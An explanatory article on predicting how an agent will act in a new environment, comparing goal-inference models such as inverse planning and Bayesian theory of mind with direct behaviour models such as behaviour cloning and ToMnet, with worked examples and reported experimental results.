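# Predicting an agent in a new environment: inferring its goals or modelling its behaviour directly

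## The prediction task and the two kinds of model

Cognitive scientists, roboticists and AI researchers all try to predict how an agent they have watched will act when its surroundings change. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a program, as long as it chooses between actions. An observer can infer the agent's goals and then work out how something with those goals would act in the new surroundings. Or the observer can learn a rule that maps situations directly to actions and apply it again, without inferring goals. Neither method is always better. The practical question is when inferring goals improves the prediction enough to justify the extra modelling.

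People use the first method on each other all the time. Dennett's philosophical essay *True Believers* (1981) calls it the intentional strategy and breaks it into steps. The observer decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its position and purpose, and predicts that it will do what would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. Dennett compares this with other strategies. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring, for example, by assuming that it works as designed. This prediction can't be relied on outside the conditions the clock was designed for. If the clock is full of liquid helium, Dennett remarks, one has to go back to physics. A rule learned from past behaviour may likewise fail in conditions unlike those it was learned from.

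### States, actions, rewards and plans

Suppose a woman cycles from her flat to the library every Saturday. The road forks soon after she sets out. The left branch follows a canal and takes ten minutes; the right branch climbs a hill and takes fifteen. Over ten Saturdays she goes left nine times. Then the canal floods and the council closes the towpath.

Her position on the map is the state. In each state she can take certain actions. At the fork, for example, she can go left, go right or turn back. Transition rules determine what each action leads to. Before the flood, going left leads to the towpath, and afterwards it leads to a barrier. The states, actions and transition rules together make up the environment.

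A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. At the fork, hers gives about 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right. A reward function assigns a number to each state or outcome according to how much she values it, say 20 points for reaching the library and minus 1 for each minute of cycling. A goal is the simple case where she values one outcome. Planning means working out where the possible sequences of actions lead in the environment and favouring those with the highest total reward. Before the flood, the canal route is worth 20 − 10 = 10 points and the hill route 20 − 15 = 5. After it, the canal route no longer reaches the library, the hill route is still worth 5, and turning back is worth 0. Her reward function has not changed, but planning with it now gives a different policy.

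Formally, the transition rules are a function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. If that probability depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there, the environment and a reward function form a Markov decision process, the standard model in this literature. In the partially observable version, the agent sees only part of the state.

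Textbooks usually define the reward function as part of the decision process. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) makes it part of the agent instead. The environment consists only of states, actions and transition probabilities, while each agent has its own rewards, discounting of later rewards and range of sight. Two agents in the same gridworld (a board of squares with walls and objects) can then seek different objects, and one agent can keep the same preferences across boards. The prediction task needs this division because it involves predicting how the same agent will behave in a different environment.

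### The two predictors

Let $D$ stand for the behaviour that the observer has seen in environments $E_1$ to $E_n$. The new environment is $E'$, the agent's situation there is $s$, and $a$ is an action it might take. A direct behaviour model estimates

$$P(a \mid s, D)$$

with no goal or planner in between. A goal model computes

$$P(a \mid s, D, E') = \sum_R P(R \mid D)\; P(a \mid s, R, E').$$

The sum runs over candidate reward functions $R$. The first factor is the probability of $R$ given the past behaviour, and the second is the probability that an agent planning with $R$ would take action $a$ in the new environment. Statisticians call the result a posterior predictive, which is an average of the predictions from each $R$, weighted by the probability of that $R$.

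Ten Saturdays of cycling are consistent with at least two goals. The woman may want to reach the library, or she may want to ride along the water. Suppose the observer assigns probability 0.8 to the library and 0.2 to the water, and expects her to take the hill after the flood with probability 0.95 if she wants the library and 0.1 if she wants the water. The goal model then predicts the hill with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.78. A direct model that had only counted her turns at the fork would still assign probability 0.9 to left.

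In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2005) predicted paths through a new environment using a formula similar to the goal model's, with goals in place of general reward functions. They obtained the weights by inverse planning, which means inferring which goals would have made a planner act as the agent did. The psychological theories called Bayesian theory of mind and the naive utility calculus grew from similar ideas. Rabinowitz and colleagues built a direct model, a neural network called ToMnet, which predicts the probability of each next action from the current state and learned summaries of what the agent has done so far.

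The situation $s$ can include a complete map of the new environment, so a direct model's input can include the flood. But the model has no built-in procedure for working out the flood's consequences, and has to learn a substitute from examples.

### Why a goal might travel better than a policy

The woman turns left nine times in ten both because she wants to reach the library and because the canal route saves five minutes. The flood changes the roads but not her goal, and a record of her turns alone gives no way to separate the two. A goal model stores her goal separately, so it can replace the old environment with $E'$ and plan again.

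Baker and colleagues made this case against earlier plan-recognition systems, which stored what an agent does in each state. They argued that such systems need a great deal of data and fail when the structure of the environment changes unexpectedly. To show how people make these predictions, they describe experiments on infants by Gergely, Csibra and colleagues. One group of infants repeatedly watched a coloured circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object. The experimenters then moved the obstacle out of the way and showed the circle taking either the old curved path or a new straight one. The infants looked longer at the curved path, which usually indicates surprise, even though they had already seen that movement. A second group, which had watched the same jump with no obstacle, looked equally long at both paths. The first group behaved as if they had stored the circle's destination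 and expected it to move there efficiently. The experiments tested observers, so they do not show whether such expectations correctly predict what real agents do.

The argument also has limits that are clear without any experiment. Baker and colleagues were criticising policies learned in a fixed environment, and a network trained on thousands of layouts is a different sort of direct model. Some agents also have no goal to infer. Rabinowitz and colleagues began with agents that move left, right, up or down, or stay put, with fixed probabilities whatever the board looks like. Counting such an agent's moves predicts it as well on a new board as on an old one, and assuming that it plans could only add error. The second factor in the goal model's sum is an assumption about how agents turn goals into actions. If that assumption is wrong, a correct guess about the goal can still produce a bad forecast.

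### Why prediction is the test

A good fit to past behaviour does not show that an agent has a goal, because one can always construct a utility function (a close relative of the reward function) that fits. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* does this with a function that assigns 1 when the agent does what its policy dictates and 0 otherwise. Any agent maximises its own such function perfectly, but an observer must already know the policy to predict a move from it. Attributing a goal to an agent is informative only if it rules out some behaviour that the observer has not yet seen. Shah's companion essay, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, gives an example from noughts and crosses. One program searches for the best move and another looks its move up in a giant table. The two play identically, so their games fit the hypothesis "it is trying to win" equally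 well. If the rule is then reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, while the table loses to almost anyone.

A goal model therefore cannot treat every conceivable reward function as equally likely at the outset. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* includes among the properties of goal-directed behaviour that the goals come from a restricted space and that they predict actions better than rival explanations do. Baker and colleagues restricted the space to a short list of possible goals, and gave a destination alone a higher prior probability than a destination with a required route.

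More sceptically, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any such measure only reflects how well a formal model fits the system it describes. This matters little for forecasting, because the two predictors are judged by their fit anyway, provided that it is tested on behaviour that was not used to build either of them.

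### What can change

The layout may change, as when a wall goes up or a towpath closes. Costs may change while the map stays the same. For example, resurfacing the hill road might cut that ride to eight minutes. The transition rules may also change, so that a familiar action has an unfamiliar result. Strictly, a new wall is a change of this kind too, since a step into it no longer moves the agent. In noughts and crosses, if the goal is to win, a change to what counts as winning is also a change of this kind.

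A new environment may also change what the agent can see. Rabinowitz and colleagues treat eyesight as a property of the agent, but a new hedge can hide the barrier from a cyclist whose eyesight is unchanged, so she will ride up to it. To predict that, a goal model must include her beliefs as well as her rewards.

An environment can be new because other agents arrive or begin to act differently. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, a study of human-robot interaction, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) used a driving simulation and trained some of their predictors on a driver near a car that held a constant speed. Those predictors then had to predict how the driver would respond to a robot car cutting in ahead. The road was the same, and the difficulty came entirely from the robot car.

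In all these cases the agent's preferences stay the same. Baker and colleagues explicitly assume a single goal that holds across environments, and they acknowledge that real goals may vary between environments.

A "new environment" can also differ slightly or greatly from those seen before. Rabinowitz and colleagues generate boards by placing walls, objects and the agent's starting square at random, then test the network on new boards from the same generator. These boards lie within the training distribution, the range of agents and environments from which the model's examples came. A change like the reversed rule in noughts and crosses is much larger, since no training example resembled it. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) observes that researchers often expect goal-directed systems to adapt well to such changes. For either predictor, success within the training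 distribution is weak evidence that it will predict well outside it.

### Scoring a prediction

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the agent took the action that the predictor had ranked as most probable. It ignores confidence. Log loss takes confidence into account:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(a_i),$$

where $P(a_i)$ is the probability that the predictor gave, in advance, to the action the agent then took in case $i$. Lower is better. Suppose that after the flood two predictors both favour the hill over turning back, one at 0.9 and the other at 0.6. If the cyclist takes the hill, both score as accurate, with log losses (using natural logarithms) of 0.11 and 0.51. If she turns back, both are wrong, and the losses are 2.30 and 0.92. A predictor that gave zero probability to what happened has an infinite loss. Blind guessing among $k$ actions costs $\log k$, which is 0.69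 for two actions and 1.61 for five. Baker and colleagues score whole paths rather than single moves, so their figures add up the losses along the way.

An agent's own randomness limits how accurately any model can predict it. In an example from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best forecast therefore has an accuracy of 80% and an expected log loss of 0.50. MacDermott and colleagues subtract this loss from 0.69, the loss of a 50/50 forecast, and use the difference, 0.19, to measure how directed the mouse is at the cheese. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69.

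That measure records how well a goal predicts behaviour in the environment under study, not how well it predicts behaviour after a change. If the set of utility functions includes Shah's construction, any agent with a fixed response to each situation gets the maximum score. An older method by Orseau and colleagues compares the two kinds of explanation directly by computing the probability that a system is better described as an "agent" or as a "device", but they tested it only in small gridworlds.

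Some robotics experiments report how well a robot does when it plans with the predictions, rather than accuracy or log loss. A worse prediction can produce a better plan. Swamy and colleagues compared a goal model of another car's driver with a direct model by the reward the robot car earned using each. When they made the simulated driver aggressive, the goal model overestimated how much the driver would slow down. Because of that error, the robot merged in front and earned more than it did with the direct model. The error helped because it happened to offset a limitation of the robot's planning, which looked only a few steps ahead.

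## Building a predictor that infers goals

In 2005 Baker and colleagues wrote out a complete goal model for an agent moving around a small maze. Their later papers change a step or two and keep the rest. The analyst describes the environment, lists the goals the agent might have and works out how a planner with each goal would act. The analyst then compares those plans with what the agent did and assigns each goal a probability. To predict what the agent will do in a new environment, the analyst plans again there for every goal and averages the results.

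### Describing the environment and listing goals

The description covers the states, the actions available in each state and the transition rules $T(s' \mid s, a)$. In the mazes, a state is the agent's square on a grid. The agent can stand still or step to any of the eight neighbouring squares unless an obstacle is in the way, and every step succeeds. Each action $a$ also has a cost $C(a)$, which is 1 for standing still or taking a straight step and about 1.41 for a diagonal step. Waiting therefore adds to the agent's total cost.

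Other activities fit the same format. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the example of golf. The state includes the ball's position, an action is a choice of club and shot, the transition rules specify where the ball is likely to land, and each stroke has a cost of 1.

The analyst specifies all of this by hand, so the model does not learn the map or the costs from watching the agent. In its basic form, the model also assumes that the agent knows the map.

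The next step is to list the candidate goals $g$ and give each a prior probability $P(g)$. The simplest goal is to reach a particular square. Baker and colleagues also allowed goals with a via-point, a square that the agent wants to pass through on its way. Almost any square could be a via-point, so there are far more of these goals than simple ones, and each gets a small share of the prior. Any goal that the analyst leaves out has a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

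### Planning for each goal

For each goal, the planner calculates how good every action is in every state:

$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V_g(s') - C(a).$$

Here $V_g(s')$ is the value of being in state $s'$ for an agent with goal $g$. In the mazes, it is the negative of the total cost the agent can expect to incur before reaching the goal. At the goal, the costs stop and the value is 0. So $Q_g(s,a)$ is the value of the state the action leads to, minus the cost of the action.

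The value of each square depends on the values of its neighbours, so the computer has to find them all together. It uses a method called value iteration, which starts from a guess, recalculates every square from the squares around it, and repeats until the values stop changing. In a straight corridor, for an agent that never makes mistakes, the square next to the goal ends up with a value of −1, the one beyond it −2, and so on. Baker and colleagues calculate the values for an agent that makes some mistakes, so their values are slightly lower. The computer has to run the whole calculation once for every goal on the list, which takes a lot of computation in large environments.

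### Turning values into action probabilities

If the model assumed that agents always take the best action, one false step would rule out the agent's true goal for good. Softmax rationality avoids this by giving every action some probability:

$$P(a \mid s, g, E) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q_g(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q_g(s,a')\right)}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it comes closer to always choosing the best one.

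If the cyclist at the fork wants the library, going left is worth 10 points to her, going right is worth 5 and turning back is worth 0. With $\beta = 0.6$, she goes left with a probability of about 0.95 and right with about 0.05, and hardly ever turns back. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probabilities of going left, going right and turning back are about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

The relative probability of two actions depends only on the difference in their values. One is $\exp(\beta \times \text{difference})$ times as probable as the other, so the agent often makes mistakes that waste a minute but rarely makes one that wastes half an hour. $\beta$ therefore has meaning only relative to the units of reward and cost, since doubling every reward and cost has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. The analyst has to choose $\beta$ or fit it to data. Real agents may also make other kinds of mistakes that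 no choice of $\beta$ would capture.

### Updating on behaviour and planning again

Suppose that the observer has seen the agent take path $D_i$ in environment $E_i$, for $i$ from 1 to $n$. The probability of a path under a goal is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(g \mid D) \propto P(g) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(D_i \mid g, E_i), \qquad P(D_i \mid g, E_i) = \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, g, E_i).$$

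This version assumes that the observer sees each action and that the outcome of every action is certain. If the observer sees only the agent's positions, the model adds up the probabilities of all the actions that could have led from one position to the next.

The model scores each path against the map on which it was taken, so a curved path is evidence for a via-point if it crosses an empty room but not if it goes around a wall. Sometimes the behaviour carries no information about the goal. If a cyclist who wanted the library and one who wanted the water would both turn left 95% of the time, observing left turns on ten Saturdays doesn't change the probabilities of the two goals from their prior values.

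To predict the agent's behaviour in the new environment $E'$, the analyst supplies a new map, runs the planner again for each goal and averages the resulting predictions, weighting each by $P(g \mid D)$. The analyst reuses the goal probabilities and $\beta$ but no longer needs the action values from the old environment. This method assumes that the agent still wants the same thing.

### Testing the model on human observers

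Baker and colleagues designed and tested this procedure as a theory of how people understand each other. In their experiments, a participant watches an animated path and rates which goal the agent has, or which way it will go next. The model receives the same path, and the researchers measure how closely its answers match the participants' ratings. The experimenters drew these paths themselves rather than recording them from a real agent. A close match shows that the model judges agents as people do. It would show that the model predicts agents correctly only if people do too, which these experiments do not test.

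Baker and colleagues already claimed in 2005 that the model can predict behaviour when the constraints on an agent change. As evidence, they ran it on a version of the obstacle jumps that Gergely, Csibra and colleagues had shown to infants, and its predictions followed the same pattern as the infants' looking times. In the condition with no obstacle, the model had little preference between the straight path and the curved one because it had inferred a via-point.

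Another simulation drew on a study in which infants watched an adult switch on a light-box by pressing it with her forehead. When the adult's hands were free, most infants copied the odd movement a week later. When she had wrapped herself in a blanket and could not use her hands, most pressed the box with their hands instead. In the maze version, Baker and colleagues gave the model three identical curved paths, either with or without an obstacle to go around. The model predicted that the agent would later take a straight path if there had been an obstacle, and another curved path if there had not. The recorded movements were the same in both cases, so the predictions differed only because the model accounted for what else the agent could have done.

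The paper's new experiment asked sixteen adults about a mouse running to a piece of cheese (not the mouse in MacDermott and colleagues' example). In one condition the mouse always ran more or less directly to the cheese. In the other it first ran to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box, wherever it had started. After each of four runs, the participants rated which of two paths the mouse would take from a new starting place. Those in the direct condition always favoured the direct path. Those in the other condition began with the same preference but moved further towards the detour with every run, as the Bayesian model did. Because two parameters for converting the model's odds into ratings were fitted to the participants' answers, this gradual shift is better evidence for the model than how closely its ratings matched theirs. The experiment tested predictions only for new starting places,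 with the box and the position of the cheese unchanged.

### Choosing what counts as a goal

The 2009 experiments kept the same planner but varied the list of goals. In the single-goal model, the agent heads for one place, and any detour counts as a mistake. In the subgoal model, the agent can pass through an intermediate place first. In the changing-goal model, the agent can switch goals on the way.

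Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, give the formulas for changes of mind. With $k$ possible goals, the agent keeps its current goal after each step with probability $1 - \gamma$ and switches to each of the others with probability $\gamma/(k-1)$. With three goals and $\gamma = 0.1$, these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05. Before each update, the model spreads its probabilities over the goals in these proportions, and then it applies Bayes' rule to the latest step:

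$$P(g_t \mid s_{1:t+1}) \propto P(s_{t+1} \mid g_t, s_t) \sum_{g_{t-1}} P(g_t \mid g_{t-1})\, P(g_{t-1} \mid s_{1:t}).$$

A model that allows the agent's goal to change gives less weight to older evidence. If the agent turns sharply towards a different object, the model can infer that the agent has changed its goal instead of treating the turn as a mistake.

Baker and colleagues also included a simpler heuristic that uses only the agent's last move and takes the goal to be whatever the agent moved towards. They built it as an extreme case of the changing-goal model, letting the goal change freely after every step. The heuristic still infers a goal, so it is not a direct behaviour model, which would map situations straight to actions.

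In the first experiment, 16 people watched partial paths through a maze with three marked objects and rated which one the agent was heading for. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which object had been the agent's goal at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four example paths and predicted which of two routes the agent would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlations between each model and the average ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship. Baker and colleagues fitted the parameters on some of the scenarios and calculated the correlations on others.

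| Model | Goal judged during the path | Earlier goal judged afterwards | Route predicted from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last-move heuristic did almost as well as the best model at judging a goal during the path. On most paths the agent walks towards what it wants, so its last move shows its goal. The heuristic and the model gave different results in mazes where the wall had a gap. An agent that goes around such a wall probably does not want object B, because the gap would have been a shorter way to reach B. People kept this in mind, rating A nearly twice as likely as B even when the latest steps fitted both equally well. The heuristic rated the two about equal in these cases.

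The third experiment matters most for prediction, and here the heuristic did much worse than the subgoal model. The changing-goal model did no better than the heuristic, and the single-goal model did not track people's ratings at all, although both plan. The single-goal model always predicted the most direct route. The changing-goal model inferred a change of goal from each detour and so predicted more changes in future. Baker and colleagues had to extend both this model and the heuristic before testing them, because neither naturally generalises to a new starting place. The subgoal model succeeded because the agent in the examples appeared to have a subgoal and the analysts had included subgoals among the possible goals. Its confidence in a subgoal, like people's, rose when the detour was longer or when paths from different starting places passed through the same square.

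No model was best in all three experiments, so an analyst needs a way to choose between them. Baker and colleagues calculated the joint probability of all the paths in an experiment under each model. This probability was highest under the changing-goal model in the first two experiments and under the subgoal model in the third, and the same models best matched people's ratings in those experiments. Behaviour can therefore help an analyst choose between lists of goals, provided that the analyst has already written down a suitable one.

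The value of $\beta$ did not carry over from one task to another either. It was 2.0 for the best-fitting model in the first experiment, 0.5 in the second and 5.0 in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that the low value in the second experiment may be partly due to the instructions, which said that scientists were unsure how the agents decided where to go.

The 2009 paper says that its method can handle a changed environment, but its prediction test changed only the starting point and kept the maze and destination the same.

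### Adding what the agent sees and believes

These models assume that the agent knows the whole map, so they cannot explain why an agent would look for something that is not there. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) extended the approach to infer beliefs and desires together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) developed the version described here and tested it on a story about food trucks.

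A student leaves his office to find lunch on a campus with two parking spaces for food trucks. Three trucks might use them, selling Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food. He can see the Korean truck in the nearer space, but a building hides the farther one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and buys Korean food. People who watched this concluded that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though that truck never appeared in the scene.

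To reproduce this judgement, the model has to represent what the agent sees and believes. Let $w$ be the true situation, $o$ what the agent sees, $b_0$ and $b_1$ its beliefs before and after looking, and $R$ its reward function. For a single action,

$$P(b_0, b_1, R, o, w \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b_1, R)\; P(b_1 \mid o, b_0)\; P(o \mid w)\; P(b_0, R, w).$$

The factors, from right to left, are the prior, what the agent would see from where it stands, how it would revise its beliefs, and how it would then act. The agent sees everything in its line of sight, revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses actions by softmax. The analyst now has to supply more by hand, including the rules of vision, a list of the ways the world might be and a prior over the agent's initial beliefs.

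The model has to infer beliefs and desires together because each affects what an action reveals about the other. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Korean food is worth 6 to the student and Mexican food 10. Walking to the Korean truck costs 1. Walking around the building costs 3, and coming back to the Korean truck costs another 3. Going straight to the Korean truck is worth 6 − 1 = 5. Going to look is worth 10 − 3 = 7 if the Mexican truck is there and 6 − 3 − 3 = 0 if it is not. He should look only if he thinks the chance that the Mexican truck is there is above 5/7, or about 0.71. If Mexican food were worth 20 to him, a chance of about 0.29 would be enough. His walk around the building could therefore mean that he was fairly confident, or that he was very keen on Mexican food.

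If the Mexican truck parks next to the Korean one tomorrow, a model that infers these preferences will predict that he goes to the Mexican truck, although no one has seen him buy Mexican food. Baker and colleagues did not test this kind of prediction. They asked sixteen people to rate the agent's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In a second experiment, 176 people knew which food the agent preferred but could not see the carts, some of which might be closed, and had to work out where each cart was from the agent's path.

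The researchers compared the full model with two reduced versions, one in which the agent knows where everything is and one in which walking takes no effort. They also built a cue-based alternative that does no planning. It converts features of the movement, such as whether the agent moved towards a truck, directly into a rating, using weights fitted to the participants' ratings. The correlations with people's judgements were as follows.

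| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The cue-based model matched people's judgments of beliefs as well as the full model did, but Baker and colleagues point out that its ratings fell into two clusters with little variation within them, which a correlation can hide. It did worse on desires and cart locations. Its correlation of 0.61 for cart locations is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.83, but even the top of that range is below the full model's interval of 0.86 to 0.94. The cue-based model also needed ten fitted weights for the first experiment and a new set of 48 for the second, while the full model used the same account of seeing, believing and planning in both.

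The full model's high score for desires came mainly from capturing differences between types of scenario. There were seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far space and coming back. Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had almost no correlation with people's ratings of desires (0.07), though those ratings varied little within a type. For beliefs, the model did capture some of the variation within types.

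The researchers also left out five of the original 78 scenarios because the agent's behaviour in them did not fit the assumption of rationality. That is reasonable in a study of how people interpret sensible behaviour. A forecaster can't leave out such cases, because real agents will sometimes do things that don't fit the model.

Baker and colleagues discuss the gap between people's judgements and the truth. They suggest that people may plan efficiently when walking towards food, because our species has faced that problem for a very long time, so assuming rationality gives the right answer there. In other settings, people may expect others to be rational when they are not. The model would then still describe the observers correctly but make wrong predictions about the people they observe.

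### Weighing rewards against costs

The drop in the scores when walking is free suggests that people pay attention to effort when they judge what someone wants. Gweon, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, made this the centre of a broader theory. They propose that even young children assume that others choose whatever gives them the most reward relative to its cost, or

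$$U = R - C,$$

where $U$ is the utility of a choice, $R$ its reward and $C$ its cost. They argue that the same assumption helps people to judge what others know, how competent they are and whether they are friendly.

A choice that takes more effort usually reveals more about a person's preferences. Suppose a man can get an apple with 1 point of effort or a banana from across the room with 4. If he fetches the banana, it must be worth at least 3 points more to him than the apple. If he takes the apple, he may prefer apples, like both equally or prefer bananas by up to 3 points. Suppose the observer starts out treating every difference between the two rewards as equally likely, from 5 points in favour of the apple to 5 in favour of the banana. Seeing him fetch the banana rules out 80% of that range, while seeing him take the apple rules out only 20%. Under softmax rationality, the limits are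 less sharp because he might have made a mistake, but fetching the banana is still more informative here.

In the maze experiments, the analyst fixed the cost of each step in advance. But people differ in how much they mind walking, and a quantitative version of the naive utility calculus infers both costs and rewards from the routes that agents take. In tests, it matched people's judgements better than models that infer only a goal, though this result, like the one from the food trucks, is evidence about the people observing the agent.

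Separating what someone prefers from how much he minds walking matters for prediction when distances change. Suppose two men both take an apple over a banana that is farther away. One prefers apples, while the other values the banana 2 points more but loses 3 points for the extra walk. If someone now puts the banana next to the apple, the first man should still take the apple and the second should switch. A single choice is not enough to tell them apart. Watching each man choose repeatedly between two identical apples at different distances would help, because how often he picks the nearer one shows how much he minds the walk.

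## Building a predictor that learns behaviour directly

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to build a direct behaviour model. The observer records pairs of situations and actions, $(s_1, a_1)$ to $(s_N, a_N)$, and trains a network to predict the action from the situation. The network outputs a probability for each action, and training adjusts its weights, $\theta$, to reduce the log loss on the recorded actions.

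De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, trace the method back to 1964 and note that careful engineering has made it work on several practical problems. Most researchers use it to make a machine act like the person it copies, for example to drive a car, but an observer can use the same network to forecast what that person will do.

### Where cloning fails

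The loss measures prediction error only in the recorded situations. The woman from the earlier example never met a barrier on the towpath in ten Saturdays of cycling to the library, so nothing in training determines what the network predicts when she does. It will still output probabilities, possibly confident ones. If the barrier changes only a few of its inputs, it may well predict that she rides on. Recording more Saturdays on the open towpath would not help.

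Errors also grow when a model has to predict a long stretch of behaviour. Suppose a cloned policy follows a route with many junctions and has a 1% chance of a wrong turn at each. A wrong turn takes it onto streets that the cyclist never used, where it has no examples of how to get back, so assume that it stays lost. On average, it will be off the route at 0.53 junctions out of 10, or 37 out of 100. A clone that could rejoin the route at once would go wrong at an average of only 0.1 junctions out of 10, or 1 out of 100.

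Ross and Bagnell derived a general bound in 2010. Let $\epsilon$ be the clone's probability of error in the states that the expert visits, and let at most one point of reward be at stake in each of $T$ steps. The reward that the clone loses is then at most of order

$$\min\{T,\; \epsilon T^2\}.$$

The $T^2$ appears because the first mistake can come at any of the $T$ steps, with a probability of about $\epsilon$ each time, and can spoil all the remaining steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid the $T^2$ in the worst case, even if it can query the expert while it learns.

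The usual remedy for compounding errors is to consult the expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, a method in which the clone acts, the expert says what to do in the states the clone reaches, and the clone is retrained on the answers. An observer who can only watch the agent cannot do this. A forecaster who predicts one move at a time still avoids most of the compounding, because each prediction starts from the agent's actual state. Errors compound again when the forecaster needs the whole path in advance and has to feed the model its own predictions.

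De Haan and colleagues identified a third failure, causal confusion, in which the network relies on something that accompanies an action without causing it. In their example, a network learns to drive from pictures of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. This fits the recordings very well but fails on the road, because the light comes on only after braking has started. A network given pictures without the dashboard has to use cues on the road, such as a pedestrian, and drives better.

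A forecaster would have trouble with the brake light too. It would correctly predict that a braking driver keeps braking but miss the moment when braking starts. If the bulb failed, it would predict that the driver never brakes.

To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues took standard control tasks and video games and added the agent's previous action to the network's input. In Pong, this lowered the loss on demonstrations the network had not trained on, but the clone scored worse when it played. Across the tasks, clones with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never matched them. De Haan and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues' results from a realistic driving simulation. A network that was given the car's past positions did better on unseen demonstrations than one that was not (perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower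 is better). But it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although both collision figures varied widely.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes the copycat problem, in which a predictor given past actions learns to repeat the last one. People and machines tend to continue what they were doing, so repetition predicts the next action well until the situation requires a change. A good score on held-out recordings cannot reveal this fault, because the same regularity holds there.

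De Haan and colleagues' own remedy is to train one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by questioning the expert or by letting the different versions act and comparing their rewards. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) need to do neither in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, but they must be able to choose the system's starting state. All these methods involve some intervention, so watching more of the same behaviour is not a substitute.

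### How ToMnet learns from many agents

A model trained to imitate one cyclist can use only her past behaviour. Rabinowitz and colleagues instead trained a network, ToMnet, on a population of agents, so that it could predict from brief observation what a new agent would do on a board new to both. The network has three parts, which are trained together.

The character net summarises how the agent behaved in earlier episodes. It turns each past trajectory $\tau_j$ into a short list of numbers and adds the lists up:

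$$e_{\text{char}} = \sum_{j} f_\theta(\tau_j).$$

This sum is the character embedding. It has two or eight numbers, depending on the experiment, and their meanings are not specified in advance.

The mental state net takes the agent's steps so far in the current episode, together with the character embedding, and produces a second summary, $e_{\text{mental}}$. Two agents with the same tastes may have seen different parts of a maze, and this summary can record the difference.

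The prediction net takes both summaries and the current state of the board, $x_t$, and outputs a probability for each next action, $\hat\pi(a \mid x_t, e_{\text{char}}, e_{\text{mental}})$. In most experiments it also predicts which object the agent will eventually take and which squares it will visit. Training adjusts all three parts to reduce the equally weighted sum of the losses on these predictions.

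In each training example, the network receives some past episodes from one agent and predicts that agent's behaviour on another board. The next example may feature a different agent, but the network uses the same weights for every agent. The weights can therefore store only what holds across the population, and anything particular to one agent has to go through the embeddings. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the weights to a Bayesian prior and the character embedding to a posterior. With no past episodes from an agent, the network predicts what a typical member of the population would do, and each episode it receives moves the prediction towards that agent's own behaviour.

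ToMnet uses amortised inference, which means that the heavy computation happens once, during training, and a new agent then needs only a quick pass through the network. It learns directly from agents' behaviour, unlike networks trained to reproduce an inverse planner's outputs.

### Random and reward-seeking agents

Rabinowitz and colleagues first tested ToMnet on the agents that ignore the board and move with fixed probabilities, because the best possible prediction for them is known. The boards were 11 by 11 squares. They drew each agent's probabilities for the five actions from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random sets of probabilities, and varied its parameter $\alpha$ between "species" of agent. At $\alpha = 0.01$ an agent nearly always repeats one action, while at $\alpha = 3$ its choices are much more mixed. The researchers trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000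 agents from each species, showing it between zero and ten single moves before it had to predict the next.

If an agent has taken an action $n$ times in $N$ observed moves, the Bayes-optimal probability that it takes that action next is

$$\frac{\alpha + n}{5\alpha + N}.$$

One observed move to the left raises the probability of left from 0.20 to 0.96 for the species with $\alpha = 0.01$, but only to 0.25 for the species with $\alpha = 3$. ToMnet learned to approximate these probabilities without being given the formula.

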